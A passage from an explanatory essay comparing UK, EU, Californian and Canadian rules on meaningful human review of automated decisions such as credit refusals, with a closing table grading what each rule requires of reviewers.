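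Designing the system does not count as involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Entering the data does not count either. The draft also excludes some cases from the rules. For example, if a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine applies that rule, a person made the decision. The bank's case differs because the estimate of 11 percent comes from evaluating the applicant's personal data, which the ICO treats as a decision, although the bank could argue that its managers chose the 8 percent limit. The ICO also lists the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of a significant decision.

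The ICO has found that human review is sometimes only a formality. Its *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, says that most of the employers the regulator dealt with believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools often made them. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green and gave the manager the candidates' answers. Although trained to review every score, the manager concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated.

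The same manager using the same screen can therefore be meaningfully involved in one decision and not in the next. He had the same position and access for both groups of candidates but used them for only one. This supports grading capacity by task and condition, but it also shows that capacity alone doesn't satisfy the law, since the manager could have assessed the red candidates and didn't.

None of this guidance is final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice, and the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* reports that the ICO expected to complete it later in 2026. Article 22D also lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, specify by regulation that certain arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

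The same Act sets a far weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a person "to accept, reject or influence the decision". A reviewer at step 0 is enough to meet this test, and Jonas would pass easily because he can reject a refusal, even though he has no grounds for doing so. The police have a third set of rules, under which their decisions avoid the rules on automated decisions only if a person is meaningfully involved. Where no one is, the police can still withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

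Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a stricter standard. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the law as patchy and confused and AI systems as opaque. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's conclusion that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee thinks the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

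This is closer to independent re-decision than to any of the three checks. The bank could meet it most convincingly by having the employee record his own view of the case before he sees the estimate. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The report's recommendations are not law. The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

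### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
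- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric features, at least two competent people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, a requirement that does not apply to credit scoring.

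Article 26 requires the bank, as the system's user, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must monitor how the system operates and generally keep its logs for at least six months. It must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

These duties imply step 2 for malfunctions, because an overseer who has to detect anomalies needs to know what normal operation looks like and have some record to compare it with. Correct interpretation requires Jonas to know at least that 11 percent is an estimated chance of default and how uncertain that estimate is, but it doesn't clearly require him to know why this applicant received that figure. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation, but this does not guarantee that the overseer understands the grounds before he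 signs.

The article is strict about the overseer's power, so Marta would not qualify because she cannot override anything. Its reliance on awareness of automation bias is probably too optimistic, because neither training nor instructions have prevented the bias in experiments.

For credit scoring, these obligations apply from 2 December 2027. A main reason for the postponement was that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were late in delivering technical standards, which the Commission had originally requested by April 2025. A supplier that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so the standards will largely decide what "effectively oversee" means in practice. EN 18229-1 covers human oversight, along with logging and transparency. If it sets requirements only for the screen and the stop button, a supplier could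 comply without measuring whether anyone catches mistakes.

In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum compare two ways of testing human oversight. An inspector with a checklist can quickly establish that a system has an override button and that the overseer attended a course, but the oversight may still be ineffective. An empirical test of how well people oversee the system is more informative, but it takes much more money and effort, and its result depends on the context. They also ask when an organisation should repeat the test, since the system, the staff and the work can change, and point out that some standards are hard to measure. "Sufficient fairness", for example, is much harder to score than a mistyped income.

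A workable compromise would be to use the checklist to reject arrangements that clearly cannot work, and run the expensive test only on the rest. For example, Jonas cannot find a mistyped income on a screen that doesn't show it, and establishing this doesn't require an experiment.

### California and Canada

Regulations from California's privacy agency define human involvement by three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. She must also analyse that output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any requirement is not met, the technology counts as replacing human decision-making, and the business must give people additional rights. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

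This definition condenses the conditions that separate Marta from Jonas. It requires the person who does the analysis to also have the authority, so the bank could not satisfy it by giving one of them the file and the other the power to decide. It implies step 2, because the reviewer has to look at information beyond the score. It does not mention the grounds of the individual decision, and a business can meet it without testing whether the analysis finds errors.

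A separate law, SB 947, deals with employers who use automated systems when they discipline or dismiss workers. The governor signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027.

Canada comes closest to having a legal scale. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire about each system before using it. The answers place the system at one of four levels according to the harm it could do, from level I, where the effects on people are brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual.

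The duties to involve people and to explain decisions grow with the level. At levels I and II, the system may decide without a person's direct involvement in the case. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points and a person must make the final decision. At level I, the department can explain common results in general terms, for example on an FAQ page. At level II, it must explain a refusal if the person asks. At levels III and IV, it must provide an explanation with every refusal.

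The Canadian levels measure stakes rather than capacity. They determine when a department needs a human decision-maker, but not what that person must be able to detect, so an official who signs level IV refusals could be at step 0. The duty to explain makes this harder to sustain, because nobody can honestly explain a refusal based on a model's output without knowing the grounds for it. The directive's training requirements also rise with the level, from documentation at level II to recurring courses at level IV, where the department must also be able to verify that staff have completed them. Completion is easier to verify than the ability to find an error, but it is much weaker evidence that staff can check a decision.

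Still, it is sensible to set a higher minimum for more harmful uses, and a regulator could apply the same principle to reviewers. A department might need no individual review for level I, step 2 for level III, and step 3 for level IV. Tests with planted errors could confirm that reviewers meet the required step.

### Ability and arrangements

Most of these rules cover who is present, what the reviewer can see, how much training she has and what she is allowed to change. This focus is partly justified, because an inspector can check authority and access in a day, and a reviewer who lacks either will fail however talented she is. Some provisions do refer to ability. The AI Act requires overseers to be able to detect anomalies, and the ICO looks at how managers behave as well as at their job descriptions. But none of the binding rules described here sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum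 false-alarm rate for reviewers. The calls for planted errors come from non-binding guidance.

Regulators give several reasons for not setting a fixed scale. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says its draft is "not a checklist", because not every question applies to every process and the circumstances of each case are decisive. It also declines to set a minimum review time, since the time needed depends on the context. The EDPS wants oversight to match the risk, with formal and robust procedures where the risk is high and lighter ones elsewhere. The ICO says its five criteria are not exhaustive.

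The Dutch authority's other, less obvious reason is that people who work through a long list of questions about human intervention can develop tunnel vision and fail to notice that the decision itself is unethical, or that nobody should use an algorithm for it. The EDPS has a related concern about systems that work only because people keep correcting them, and says an institution should not put such a system into use until it has dealt with the defects. A high grade for the reviewer could hide a bad system. For example, a bank whose reviewers catch 80 percent of wrong refusals may have a system that produces far too many of them.

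These are convincing reasons not to set one pass mark for every reviewer in every field, but much weaker reasons not to measure reviewers at all. The right detection rate for mistyped incomes may differ from the right rate for tumours, but a regulator could let the bank propose its own figure, explain it and report the results. That would allow for context and still reveal a reviewer who finds no errors. Without such evidence, a regulator has to infer ability from job descriptions and training records, which the ICO's recruitment findings show can be misleading.

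The table compares the main rules and guidance. Entries that give step 2 or 3 describe what a reviewer would need in order to do the task properly, which may be more than an inspector would check.

| Rules or guidance | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must do | What the reviewer must be able to change | Step implied | Evidence of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the European guidelines | All data relevant to the decision | Weigh the recommendation before the decision takes effect | The decision | 2, for errors in the data | None specified |
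| Dutch draft guidance | The data, the factors and roughly how the algorithm works | Consider the individual case, including facts the algorithm lacks | The outcome and, where needed, the data | 2, with some re-decision | Recommends planted errors |
| EDPS checklist, for EU institutions | The system's logic or the reasoning for each decision, and the system's limits | Review independently, with enough time | The decision; supervisors can also halt the system | 3 | Recommends detection rates, planted anomalies and tests without the system |
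| UK Article 22A, with the ICO's draft guidance | The system's logic and limits, and the data and factors behind the decision | Assess every case before the decision takes effect | The decision | 2, close to 3 | None specified, but the organisation should record the reviewer's involvement |
| UK rules for the intelligence services | Nothing specified | Have an opportunity to act | Accept, reject or influence the decision | 0 | None |
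| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Capacities, limits and the meaning of the output | Monitor the system and detect anomalies | Override the output or stop the system | 2, for malfunctions | Competence required, but no minimum detection rate |
| California's privacy regulations | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse it with other relevant information | The decision | 2 | None specified |
| Canada's directive, levels I and II | Nothing about the individual case | No direct involvement required | Nothing specified for the individual case | 0 | None for individual review |
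| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | Enough to explain each refusal | Make the final decision | The decision | 3, if the explanation is to be accurate | Completed training, which the department must be able to verify at level IV |
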